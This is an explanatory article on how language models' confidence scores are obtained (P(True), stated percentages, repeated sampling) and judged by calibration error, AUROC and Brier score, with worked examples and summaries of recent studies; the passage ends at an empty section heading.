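# Asking a language model how sure it is: one-call confidence estimates compared with repeated sampling

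## What a confidence score is for and how it is judged

A language model's wrong answers read as fluently as its right ones, so developers want each answer to come with a confidence score, a number that estimates how likely the answer is to be correct. A program can use the score to decide whether to show an answer, pass the question to a more expensive model, or call in a person. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) compares two models that are each right 90% of the time. If only one model's confidence drops when it is wrong, users can catch that model's errors, but the other's errors look just like its correct answers. The two researchers also checked the public reports on nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no figures on how well confidence matches accuracy. They offer this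 as an illustration, not a full survey, but it suggests that anyone who wants to rely on a model's confidence will have to test it first.

### Three ways to get a score

If a model answers "Thomas Jefferson" to the question "Who was the third president of the United States?", one way to score the answer is to show the model the question and answer and ask whether the answer is true. The score, called P(True), is the probability the model assigns to "True". Another way is to ask the model for its confidence as a percentage, which is called its stated confidence. Either method needs at most one short call beyond the answer itself. A third way, which takes more computation, is to ask the model the original question ten times and count the answers. If seven are Jefferson, two are Adams and one is Monroe, Jefferson scores 0.7. Researchers call this share consistency. A related measure, semantic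 entropy, is how widely the answers spread after those with the same meaning are grouped.

All of these scores come out of the same machinery. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

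Here x is the question, y is the answer and y_t is the t-th token of the answer. A product of many numbers below one quickly becomes tiny, so software usually adds the logarithms of the probabilities, called log-probabilities, instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves.

The probability of a whole answer can be a misleading confidence score, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) points out that "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer in different words. The probability is split among the phrasings, so a model can give each one a low probability even if it gets the fact right every time. A true-or-false question avoids most of this problem because the model only has to choose between two short options.

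The software writes text by repeatedly drawing a token at random, according to the model's probabilities, and adding it to the text. This is called sampling, and it is why the same question can get different answers. The temperature (T) controls how random the draw is. The software divides the model's raw token scores by T before converting them into probabilities. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at T = 1, they have 94% and 6% at T = 0.5, and 67% and 33% at T = 2. Near T = 0, the software almost always draws the more likely token. A count of agreeing answers therefore depends on the temperature, and ten answers sampled near T = 0 will agree almost perfectly whether or not they are right.

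A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions, often using people's ratings of its responses as the reward (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). The result is an instruction-tuned model, such as a chat assistant. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic ran nearly all of their 2022 experiments on base models of up to 52 billion parameters. They warned that models with further training would be less well calibrated and that some of their methods might not work as well on them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that instruction tuning and RLHF make a model's confidence match its accuracy less closely, even while accuracy improves.

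The service that runs the model also limits the choice of score. Some services return log-probabilities along with the text, and others return only text. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a user quotes the error that most GPT-5 models return: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". (A reasoning model writes out a long stretch of working before its answer.) Another thread there, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, traces the restriction back to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. These are users' reports, and one user did get some log-probabilities from GPT-5.1. OpenAI's reference page, *Create chat completion*, warns only that the available options differ between models, particularly the newer reasoning models. When a service returns only text, its users can't see the probability the model gives to "True", but they can still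 ask for a percentage or count how many repeated answers agree.

### Calibration, discrimination and three measures

A confidence score can be good in two separate ways. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy, so if a score is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the answers scored at 80% are right. Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of the scores' exact values.

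The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts N answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin b a weight according to the number of answers n_b in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\,\bigr|$$

A calibration error of zero is perfect. The evaluator chooses the bins. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers, while others use bins of equal width.

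AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one right and one wrong answer at random, bet that the right one has the higher score, and AUROC is how often the bet wins. With n₊ right answers and n₋ wrong ones, whose scores are s⁺ and s⁻,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+}\sum_{j=1}^{n_-}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[s_i^+ > s_j^-] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i^+ = s_j^-]\Bigr)$$

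where **1**[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The half credit for ties matters more than it may seem to, because models tend to write the same few percentages again and again. The formula in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) counts only strict wins, and taken literally it would give a model that always writes "90%" an AUROC of 0 where the usual convention gives 0.5.

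The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence p_i and the outcome y_i, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and both calibration and discrimination affect it.

### Ten answers, three models

Suppose three models each answer the same ten questions and get the same six right. They differ only in the confidence they assign to their answers.

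| | Confidence in the six right answers | Confidence in the four wrong answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Model B | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Model C | 95% | 85% | 0.37 | 1.0 | 0.29 |

Model A has all its answers in one bin, with confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.6, so its ECE is 0.30. Model B's confidence equals its accuracy, so its ECE is zero. Model C's answers fall into two bins. Its confidence is 0.05 too low on the right answers and 0.85 too high on the wrong ones, so its ECE is the weighted average 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37. AUROC is computed over the 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. For models A and B, the two answers in every pair have the same confidence, so the AUROC is 0.5. For Model C, the right answer has the higher confidence in all 24 pairs, so the AUROC is 1.

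Model B has a perfect ECE and Model C has the worst of the three, but only Model C's scores would help anyone find the mistakes, because all its answers at 95% are right and all those at 85% are wrong. Model C's scale is easy to correct, since a few answers with known outcomes would show that 85% from this model means the answer is wrong. Rescaling can't help Model B, because it gives every answer the same score and the rescaled scores would also be identical. ECE therefore doesn't measure how well scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

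Model C also shows how much ECE depends on the bins. With bins 20 points wide, its 85% and 95% answers fall into the same bin, the average confidence is 0.91, and the ECE is 0.31, even though the model is the same.

The Brier score puts Model C between the other two, and a standard decomposition explains why. Apart from small binning errors, the Brier score equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Resolution measures how far accuracy at each confidence level departs from overall accuracy, so it is high when the score separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Uncertainty is overall accuracy times one minus overall accuracy, which is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for all three models. Model B has no reliability error and no resolution, so its Brier score is 0.24. Model C has the highest possible resolution, 0.24, but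 the scale of its confidence scores gives it a slightly larger reliability error of 0.29.

The uncertainty term also means that Brier scores are comparable only when they come from the same set of questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Brier scores to judge the stated confidence of 15 leading models on one shared set. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score, 0.103. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models with reasonable accuracy did worse than the benchmark's "calibrated-random" baseline.

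Real models behave like the imaginary ones. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled stated confidence from three open models. Fewer than 5% of responses gave a confidence below 50%, and confidence was high on right and wrong answers alike, which is close to Model A. They then trained one of the three, Qwen3-8B, with a reward that included the Brier score. ECE fell but AUROC did not rise, so the training moved the model some way from A towards B.

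In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared two confidence signals on 842 questions, using Qwen2.5 models of at most 7 billion parameters. One was stated confidence (five verbal labels converted to probabilities and then recalibrated), and the other was agreement among ten sampled answers. Stated confidence had the better ECE, 0.033 against 0.068 in ten bins, but agreement had twice the resolution and the better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171. The stated scores looked calibrated because they clustered near the models' overall accuracy of 28%, much as Model B's do. A third signal, from a classifier applied to the models' internal activations, had an ECE of 0.034 with ten bins and 0.050 with fifteen, which is a reason to distrust small differences in ECE between papers.

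### Withholding the least confident answers

A common use for a confidence score is selective answering, in which the system gives the answers that score above a cut-off and withholds the rest. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The area under the risk–coverage curve summarises the two in one figure. It is the average over i of the error rate among the i most confident answers, as *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) sets out. For Model C, that error rate is zero for i = 1 to 6 and then 1/7, 2/8, 3/9 and 4/10, so the average is 0.11. The scores from Models A and B give no basis for ordering the answers, so their expected figure is 0.40.

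*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) gives the highest accuracy a system can reach when it answers only the questions it is most confident about. If its accuracy on all questions is a, a perfect confidence ranking keeps accuracy at 100% until coverage, the share of questions answered, reaches a. At any higher coverage c, accuracy is a/c. With a perfect ranking, a system that gets six out of ten questions right can answer 60% of them without error, or 80% of them at 75% accuracy. Rabanser and Papernot also show that rescaling the scores without changing their order does little to bring a real system closer to this limit, because it keeps much the same answers at a given coverage. Selective answering therefore depends mostly on discrimination, which is how well the scores rank correct answers above wrong ones.

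Calibration matters when the cut-off has to be set without labelled answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses a scoring rule with a threshold τ between 0 and 1, in which a right answer earns 1 − τ points, a wrong answer loses τ and abstaining earns nothing. If the answer is right with probability p, answering earns p − τ on average, so the system should answer when p is above τ. Suppose τ is 0.8 and the three models' scores are read as probabilities. Model C's scores are all above 0.8, so it answers all ten questions and ends with 6 × 0.2 − 4 × 0.8 = −2 points. Model B's scores are never above 0.8, so it answers none and ends with zero. Model C does worse even though it ranks its answers perfectly and Model B's ranking is useless. If somebody with labelled answers moves Model C's cut-off to 90%, it earns 1.2 points, the maximum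 possible.

Terven and colleagues measured how much a better ranking helps when filtering answers to trivia questions. They filtered Qwen3-14B's answers by P(True), and over two thresholds the filter let through 20.2% of the answers, 23.0% of them wrong. A separate scorer, trained on 8,000 answers marked right or wrong, let through 30.9%, with 14.5% wrong. They had rescaled both scores on the same separate questions, so a difference in scale is unlikely to explain the gain. On a second set of questions, with the scaling unchanged, the trained scorer received a lower score than a system that never answers.

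### What is in dispute

It is still unclear whether one short question can replace many samples. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open reasoning models, which produce a long stretch of working for every sample. In science and engineering subjects, a single stated number reached an AUROC of 0.738, against 0.732 for agreement among five samples and 0.755 among eight. In mathematics, the stated number reached 0.713, against 0.761 and 0.794 for agreement. On these figures, the answer depends on the subject and on how many samples the user is willing to run. There is also disagreement about why a model's own estimate is sometimes poor. Perhaps nothing inside the model separates its right answers from its wrong ones, in which case no change of wording or scale will help. Or the information is there but the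 stated number reflects it badly, in which case a better question or a small correction might recover it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a stated number mixes the two problems. A high AUROC with a large ECE, as in Model C, points to the reporting, since the ranking is intact. An AUROC near 0.5 is harder to interpret, because a model that writes "90%" after every answer may have no internal information that separates right answers from wrong ones, or may only have learned to write "90%".

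## The case for asking whether an answer is true

P(True) scores an answer by the probability the model gives the word "True" as its next token when it checks that answer. The method relies on this probability varying between answers, which it may do even if the model writes "90%" after every one, because that habit doesn't directly affect the score. The case for P(True) rests mostly on experiments that Kadavath and colleagues published in 2022. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans tried a similar score on arithmetic problems in the same year.

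### From an answer to a probability

The software first samples an answer to the question at a temperature of 1. Suppose the answer is "Thomas Jefferson". The software then puts the question and the answer into a new prompt:

```
Question: Who was the third president of the United States?
Proposed answer: Thomas Jefferson
Is the proposed answer:
(A) True
(B) False
The proposed answer is:
```

The prompt stops just where the model would name an option, so the next token should be one of the two letters. The software reads the probability of each letter and works out what share of their total belongs to A:

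$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p(\text{A})}{p(\text{A}) + p(\text{B})}$$

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) uses the same ratio with the words "True" and "False" in place of the letters.

The division (renormalising) is needed because the model always leaves some probability for other tokens, such as the first word of an explanation. If A has a probability of 0.54, B has 0.18 and all other tokens together have 0.28, P(True) is 0.54 / 0.72 = 0.75. A service that returns log-probabilities would give −0.616 for A and −1.715 for B. Only the difference between them, 1.099, matters. Since e to the power 1.099 is about 3, A is three times as likely as B.

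Renormalising also discards the total probability the model gave to A and B. A model that gives A 0.006 and B 0.002 scores 0.75 as well, even though it put more than 99% of its probability on replies that don't answer the question. It is worth checking that A and B together hold most of the probability before trusting the ratio.

### Why judge a fixed answer

Kadavath and colleagues started with multiple-choice tests. On BIG Bench, a collection of test tasks, their models' probabilities matched accuracy well when the options had letters and the model only had to pick one. The match was worse when the model had to write out the whole option, which brings back the problem that one answer can be worded in many ways.

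The researchers also wanted to know whether a model could judge a single answer, since a multiple-choice question only requires it to pick the best option. When they replaced the last option in each question with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration fell sharply. Even the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, picked the new option too rarely, and adding 20 worked examples to the prompt didn't help. True-or-false questions, which paired each BIG Bench question once with its right answer and once with a randomly chosen wrong one, worked much better. The largest model's P(True) was close to its accuracy except near 0 and 1, where the model was overconfident.

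Judging one answer at a time also avoids a weakness of measuring how much sampled answers vary. On HumanEval, a test in which the model writes short Python functions, larger models solved harder problems but also wrote more varied correct solutions, so the spread of their answers became a worse guide to whether they could solve a problem. P(True) is computed for a single program, so the existence of other correct programs need not lower it.

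A further practical advantage, according to *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026), is that a score taken from log-probabilities doesn't depend on how well the model expresses its confidence in writing.

The more ambitious argument is that checking an answer may be easier than producing one. Kadavath and colleagues compared models' accuracy on all their answers with their accuracy on the answers where P(True) was above 0.5, and found that the gap grew with model size. They took this as a sign that larger models improve faster at checking than at answering.

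That inference is weaker than it looks, because the gap depends on how often the model is right. Consider a checker that passes 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If 10% of the answers are right, 21% of those that pass will be right, a gain of 11 points. If 50% are right, 70% of those that pass will be right, so the same checker produces a gain of 20 points. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which models of each size checked answers from models of every size. The researchers scored it by AUROC, which doesn't depend on the share of right answers. Larger models were better checkers, even of their own answers.

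The argument also fits some tasks better than others. A model can work through a program or a sum step by step and may find a mistake. But checking that Jefferson was the third president takes the same knowledge as naming him, although seeing the name might help a model recall it.

### What the 2022 experiments found

The main experiments used base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters on five kinds of task:

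- TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions
- Lambada, where the model fills in a missing word at the end of a passage
- arithmetic problems
- GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, where the model had to judge a full written solution
- HumanEval

Without examples from the task at hand, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Kadavath and colleagues call this condition "zero-shot", although their prompt included six worked examples they had written themselves. They say it was the first prompt they tried and that they didn't refine it. The largest model's right answers still clearly tended to score higher than its wrong ones, but on arithmetic nearly all its answers scored above 0.5, right or wrong.

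The remedy was to put 20 examples from the same task in the prompt, each with a question, a proposed answer and the correct verdict. This mainly improved calibration and helped AUROC less, so the examples taught the model more about using the scale than about telling right answers from wrong ones. The method still takes one call, since the model produces a single token, but the prompt is longer and somebody has to label 20 answers. Kadavath and colleagues drew their examples at random from the test set, so a developer whose examples come from slightly different questions may not do as well.

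With the examples in the prompt, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right far more often than the average answer. Prompts with 20 examples generally worked better than those with six, but on GSM8K and HumanEval, filtering at 0.5 seemed to work better with six. The researchers suggest that the length of the answers may be the reason.

Models were also worse at judging their own answers than answers from other sources. The wrong answers in the BIG Bench test were random options, many of them probably easy to reject, whereas a model's own wrong answer is one it already rates as likely. Answers from smaller models were easier to classify as right or wrong, whatever the size of the model doing the checking. Using a larger model to check a smaller one's answers may therefore work better than having either check its own, but it means paying for two models.

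In these experiments, the smallest models got almost every GSM8K and HumanEval problem wrong, so they could earn a good (low) Brier score by giving every answer a P(True) near zero. Their low scores therefore don't show that they can tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

### Showing the model its other answers

Kadavath and colleagues improved the method by sampling five answers and listing them all in the prompt before asking about one of them. In their example, the five answers to the question about the third president are James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson again and George Washington, and they ask the model whether Monroe is right. The list gives the model the alternatives and shows that Jefferson came up twice.

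This helped considerably on the short-answer tasks (trivia, Lambada and arithmetic). It helped less on GSM8K and HumanEval, where each answer is a page of working or a program. Of the three versions compared, the one with both five sampled answers and 20 examples had the best Brier score on every task.

This version needs five full answers plus the check, so it is no longer a one-call estimate. The model may also score an answer highly simply because it appears several times in the list. Counting agreement among the same five answers measures that repetition without a sixth call, which makes it the fair comparison for this version. The summary charts at the start of the original paper, which show how well the 52-billion-parameter model separates right answers from wrong ones, come from this six-call version. They don't show how well a one-call estimate works.

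### Predicting success before answering

Estimating P(True) requires an answer to judge. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", the probability that the model will answer a question correctly if it tries. A system could use this estimate to decide whether to look something up or pass the question on before generating an answer.

The training works as follows. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and marked them. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training data. They then added a small output layer (a value head) to the model, which reads the model's internal state at the last token of the question and returns a probability p. Training adjusts the whole model and the new layer to reduce the loss, which for this question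 is

$$-20\ln p - 10\ln(1-p)$$

The loss is smallest when p = 20/30, so the layer learns to predict the share of answers that will be right. The researchers also tried having the model write a percentage, saw no large gain in early experiments, and kept the extra layer.

The table gives the results for the 52-billion-parameter model. The researchers trained it once on TriviaQA alone and once on all four tasks in the first four rows, so neither training run included GSM8K. Here a question counts as known if more than half of the sampled answers were right.

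| Test questions | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA alone | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on TriviaQA alone | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

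P(IK) worked well on the kind of question it was trained on and transferred weakly to others. On Lambada, the model trained only on trivia gave low scores to nearly everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always giving 50%. On arithmetic, its ranking transferred very well, with an AUROC of 0.928, but its Brier score was more than four times the score after training on arithmetic, so most of the error probably came from the scale of the scores.

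P(IK) might measure only how hard a question is for models in general. To test this, the researchers trained two 12-billion-parameter models on different text and looked at the trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only it could answer and 0.408 on those only Model B could. Model B's average was 0.477 on the questions only it could answer and 0.409 on those only Model A could. The scores reflect something specific to each model, but a difference of about six points is small, and general difficulty seems to explain much of the rest.

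The score also changed with information in the prompt. P(IK) was 18% for an obscure question about which state set up a rodeo hall of fame in 2013. It rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article containing the answer before the question, although they had trained the model only on bare questions. This is encouraging for systems that look up documents before answering. But P(IK) requires access to the model's weights, so customers of a text-only service can't add it.

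### Reading the score through a commercial service

P(True) needs no training, but it needs two token probabilities, and commercial services show probabilities for only some tokens. In 2023, OpenAI showed users at most the five most likely tokens at each position (*Using logprobs*). The limit is now 20, according to the documentation of OpenAI's Java library (*Class ChatCompletionTokenLogprob.TopLogprob*). LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, gives the same maximum for Google's models. Twenty is normally enough for a two-way question, but a few details can change the score.

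Spelling can change the estimate, because "True", "true" and "True" with a space before it are different tokens, and the model may divide its probability among them. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) adds up the variants of each word before dividing the probability of "True" by the total for both words. Suppose "True" has a probability of 0.45 and its variant with a space has 0.15, while "False" has 0.10 and its variant has 0.20. Using only the plain spellings gives 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.82, and adding the variants gives 0.60 / 0.90 = 0.67.

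Another problem is that when a model is very sure, "False" may not be among the 20 most likely tokens. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) asks for a one-token "Yes" or "No" and counts any token outside the top 20 as having zero probability, so the score is exactly 1 whenever "No" is missing. The error is tiny, since a missing token can't be more likely than the twentieth on the list, but the most confident answers all end up tied at 1.

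Smith and Ferrie (2026), in *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?*, study models that take both images and text. When "False" is missing, they use the probability of "True" without renormalising, which can put answers in the wrong order. An answer with "True" at 0.97 and "False" missing scores 0.97, while one with "True" at 0.975 and "False" at 0.005 scores 0.995 after renormalising, even though "False" was more probable there. Using the twentieth token's probability in place of the missing one avoids this misordering and gives a score that is never higher than the one computed from the actual probability of "False".

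The verdict may also not be the first token, because some models begin with formatting symbols and reasoning models begin with a marker that opens their reasoning. Smith and Ferrie therefore search backwards from the end of the reply for the last "true" or "false" and read the probabilities there.

They compared 34 ways of scoring answers, using the scores to choose among answers from several models or several runs of one model. Versions of P(True) that used probabilities were among the best, although even the best methods came within half a point of the top result in only about 30% of experiments. Scoring only the written verdict, with 1 for "True" and 0 for "False", did much worse. Renormalising the probabilities tended to worsen results, contrary to earlier work. That may be specific to their task, which compares scores across models. A model that ignores the instruction to answer "True"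 or "False" gets a low raw score, and in their experiments this sometimes helped avoid choosing a weaker model's answer.

Many services now return no log-probabilities for their newest models. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them for Google's Gemini models in July 2025, but a developer's report, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, describes getting them from Gemini 2.5 Flash and not from the two newer models. According to another developer's report, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 returns them if the user turns reasoning off, but not if the user also requires the reply to follow a fixed data format. Developers often require such a format for a True/False check, so they can lose the log-probabilities even if they keep using the same model.

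Without log-probabilities, the user has to sample the True/False question repeatedly and take the share of "True" replies. If the real P(True) is 0.8, ten replies give an estimate with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10) = 0.13, and 100 replies reduce it to 0.04. The replies are short, but the model has to reread the question and answer on every call, and a reasoning model also writes out its working each time. For such a model, ten checks could cost as much as ten fresh answers. The temperature also has to be 1, because a lower setting pushes the share of "True" towards 0 or 1, and some services don't let the user set it.

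A cheaper substitute is to ask for the probability as a number in a second call. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested this on 99 trivia questions in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. The AUROC was 0.959 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.920 for DeepSeek Flash, but these figures are rough because each model made only eight or nine mistakes. When the researchers reworded the request without changing its meaning, the confidence estimates for between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a cut-off of 0.8. This method measures stated confidence, so it has the weaknesses of any number that a model writes.

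### Instruction-tuned models

Kadavath and colleagues checked the effect of further training only briefly, on models that had gone through RLHF. The probabilities of these models looked badly calibrated. The researchers explain that this training concentrates probability on whatever earns the most reward, and they found that a single temperature of 2.5 largely repaired calibration on three evaluations. For a two-way question the adjustment is

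$$p' = \frac{p^{1/2.5}}{p^{1/2.5} + (1-p)^{1/2.5}}$$

which turns 99% into 86% and 90% into 71%. Like any rescaling, it can't improve a poor ranking. They ran their tests of models checking their own answers only on base models. They also warned that more intensive training might distort the probabilities in ways no temperature could correct.

Recent tests on tuned models give conflicting rankings. Phalod gave five small open models multiple-choice questions and compared P(True) with a score that needs no extra call, the average log-probability per token of the chosen option. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, P(True) raised the AUROC of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 0.555 to 0.886. On TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions, it raised that model's AUROC only from 0.593 to 0.667. It lowered the AUROC of a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 from 0.614 to 0.494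 on TruthfulQA, and TinyLlama's from 0.562 to 0.363, which means TinyLlama's wrong answers tended to score higher than its right ones. Adding up the option's log-probabilities often worked better on TruthfulQA. These results roughly fit the idea that checking helps with slips in reasoning but does little for a false belief, though two test sets can't establish that.

Results on harder material are mostly poor. Matta and colleagues found that the scores of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model clustered near the extremes, and their AUROC was 0.596 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.61 for P(True) on three models answering questions about tables. For the Gemini model, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.507, against 0.812 for stated confidence. The 20 labelled examples that helped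 in 2022 would probably not raise these AUROCs much, since they improved calibration much more than ranking.

Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, report AUROCs from 0.441 to 0.724 for five open reasoning models on competition maths and science problems. Their measure is stricter than Phalod's because it compares right answers only with wrong answers to the same problem, so giving low scores to hard problems in general does not raise a model's AUROC. The figures are more relevant to choosing among several answers to one question than to deciding which questions to leave unanswered.

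P(True) has a further problem in conversation that single questions don't reveal. In *Not One Belief* (2026), it ranked right answers well throughout a dialogue. It hardly changed when the user repeated the question or agreed with the answer, but changed mainly when something in the dialogue contradicted the answer, so a score taken after a user objects may partly reflect the objection.

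## The case for asking for a number

When a model writes its confidence out, as a percentage or a phrase such as "very likely", a program can read it from the reply without the token probabilities that P(True) depends on. The early case for asking this way comes from two papers. The first trained a model to state its confidence, and the second found that chat models could often do this without training.

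### Training GPT-3 to state its confidence

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter base model GPT-3 to express how uncertain it was about its answers to arithmetic problems. The problems that are hard for GPT-3 differ from those that are hard for people, so it can't do well by copying the way people express doubt. The paper's test suite, CalibratedMath, has 21 kinds of problem, from addition and rounding to open-ended requests such as naming a prime number below 208. The researchers divided each kind into levels by the number of digits and the way the numbers are written.

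The researchers collected GPT-3's answers to 100 questions from each level of the training set, Add-subtract, and labeled all 100 with the percentage it got right. If GPT-3 got 59 right, every example from that level ended with "Confidence: 59%", including the 41 with wrong answers. This produced about 10,000 examples. The researchers acknowledge that the labels are crude. For example, 10 × 10 = 100 might get a low-confidence label because GPT-3 is bad at most two-digit multiplication. They stopped training after about 2,700 examples, when fitting the labels more closely no longer made the scores better at predicting whether individual answers were right.

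They then tested the model on two sets of different problems. Multiply-divide is slightly harder than the training set. Multi-answer, which contains the prime-number question and others with several right answers, is much easier. GPT-3's median accuracy across the Multi-answer levels was 65%, compared with 21% in training, so a model that stayed as confident as it was in training would be far too cautious.

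The other three scores in the comparison were the log-probability of the answer, P(True) from a model trained on whether each answer was right, and the single constant that did best on the training set. GPT-3's answers were the same for every score. In the table, squared error is the Brier score times 100, and calibration error is an ECE in percentage points with equal numbers of answers in each bin. Lower is better for both.

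| | Multi-answer, squared error | Multi-answer, calibration error | Multiply-divide, squared error | Multiply-divide, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated numbers, after training | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Log-probability of the answer | 37.4 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| P(True), after training | 33.7 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 7.1 |
| Constant | 34.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 8.5 |

Stated numbers won clearly on Multi-answer and lost to both of the other model scores on Multiply-divide. The constant helps to show how good these results are. If accuracy is a, a constant score c has a squared error of

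$$a(1-a) + (c-a)^2$$

and its calibration error is the distance between c and a. The constant's figures therefore put GPT-3's accuracy at about 58% on Multi-answer and 18% on Multiply-divide. Anyone who knew those accuracies and gave every answer the same score would have got 24.4 and 14.6. On Multi-answer, the stated numbers did better than that, although their calibration error alone cost them at least 2.7 points, so they must have separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent. On Multiply-divide they did worse than a well-chosen constant, while the answer's own log-probability did much better.

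The result also depends on the training data. When Lin and colleagues trained the model on Multiply-divide and tested it on Multi-answer, its stated confidence had a squared error of 36.3. This was lower than the other scores' errors, but writing "50%" every time would have given an error of 25. Confidence levels above 50% rarely occurred in training, and the fine-tuned model seemed to write only numbers it had seen there.

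In another version, the model chose among five words instead of writing a number. Arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" worked very slightly better than "lowest" to "highest", so the model was learning a code for its accuracy and didn't need the words' ordinary meaning. The word version scored worse than numbers on Multi-answer (29.0) and better on Multiply-divide (12.7).

The researchers also checked whether the model had only learned a rule of thumb, such as giving low confidence to sums with large numbers. They fitted a simple formula to the number of digits, the operation and the number format. It scored 17.7 on Multiply-divide, much worse than the 12.7 of the version with words, but 29.7 on Multi-answer, almost as good as that version. A confidence score can do well by judging only how hard the question is. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated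 a score that equals each question's chance of a right answer and ignores the answer given, and it had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. Training on the average accuracy of each level rewards this kind of score, because right and wrong answers at the same level have the same label.

Fine-tuning may not be necessary. With 50 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 was almost as well calibrated as it was after fine-tuning. But the experiment measured confidence by averaging the five most likely tokens, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using the number the model would have written. It therefore needed the log-probabilities that stated confidence is supposed to do without.

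A later method, *ConfTuner* (2025), avoids the crude labels. During training it reads the probability q_k that the model gives to each possible confidence token, such as k%, and compares it with the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The loss is a Brier score averaged over the tokens:

$$\sum_k q_k\left(\frac{k}{100}-y\right)^2$$

If the answer is right with probability p, the expected loss is p(1 − p) plus the average squared distance between the stated confidence, k/100, and p. The model can reduce this loss only by moving probability towards the token nearest to p, so an answer with a two-in-three chance of being right should end up with "67%". The method requires only a record of whether each answer was right, so nobody has to sort the questions into levels first.

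### Asking without training

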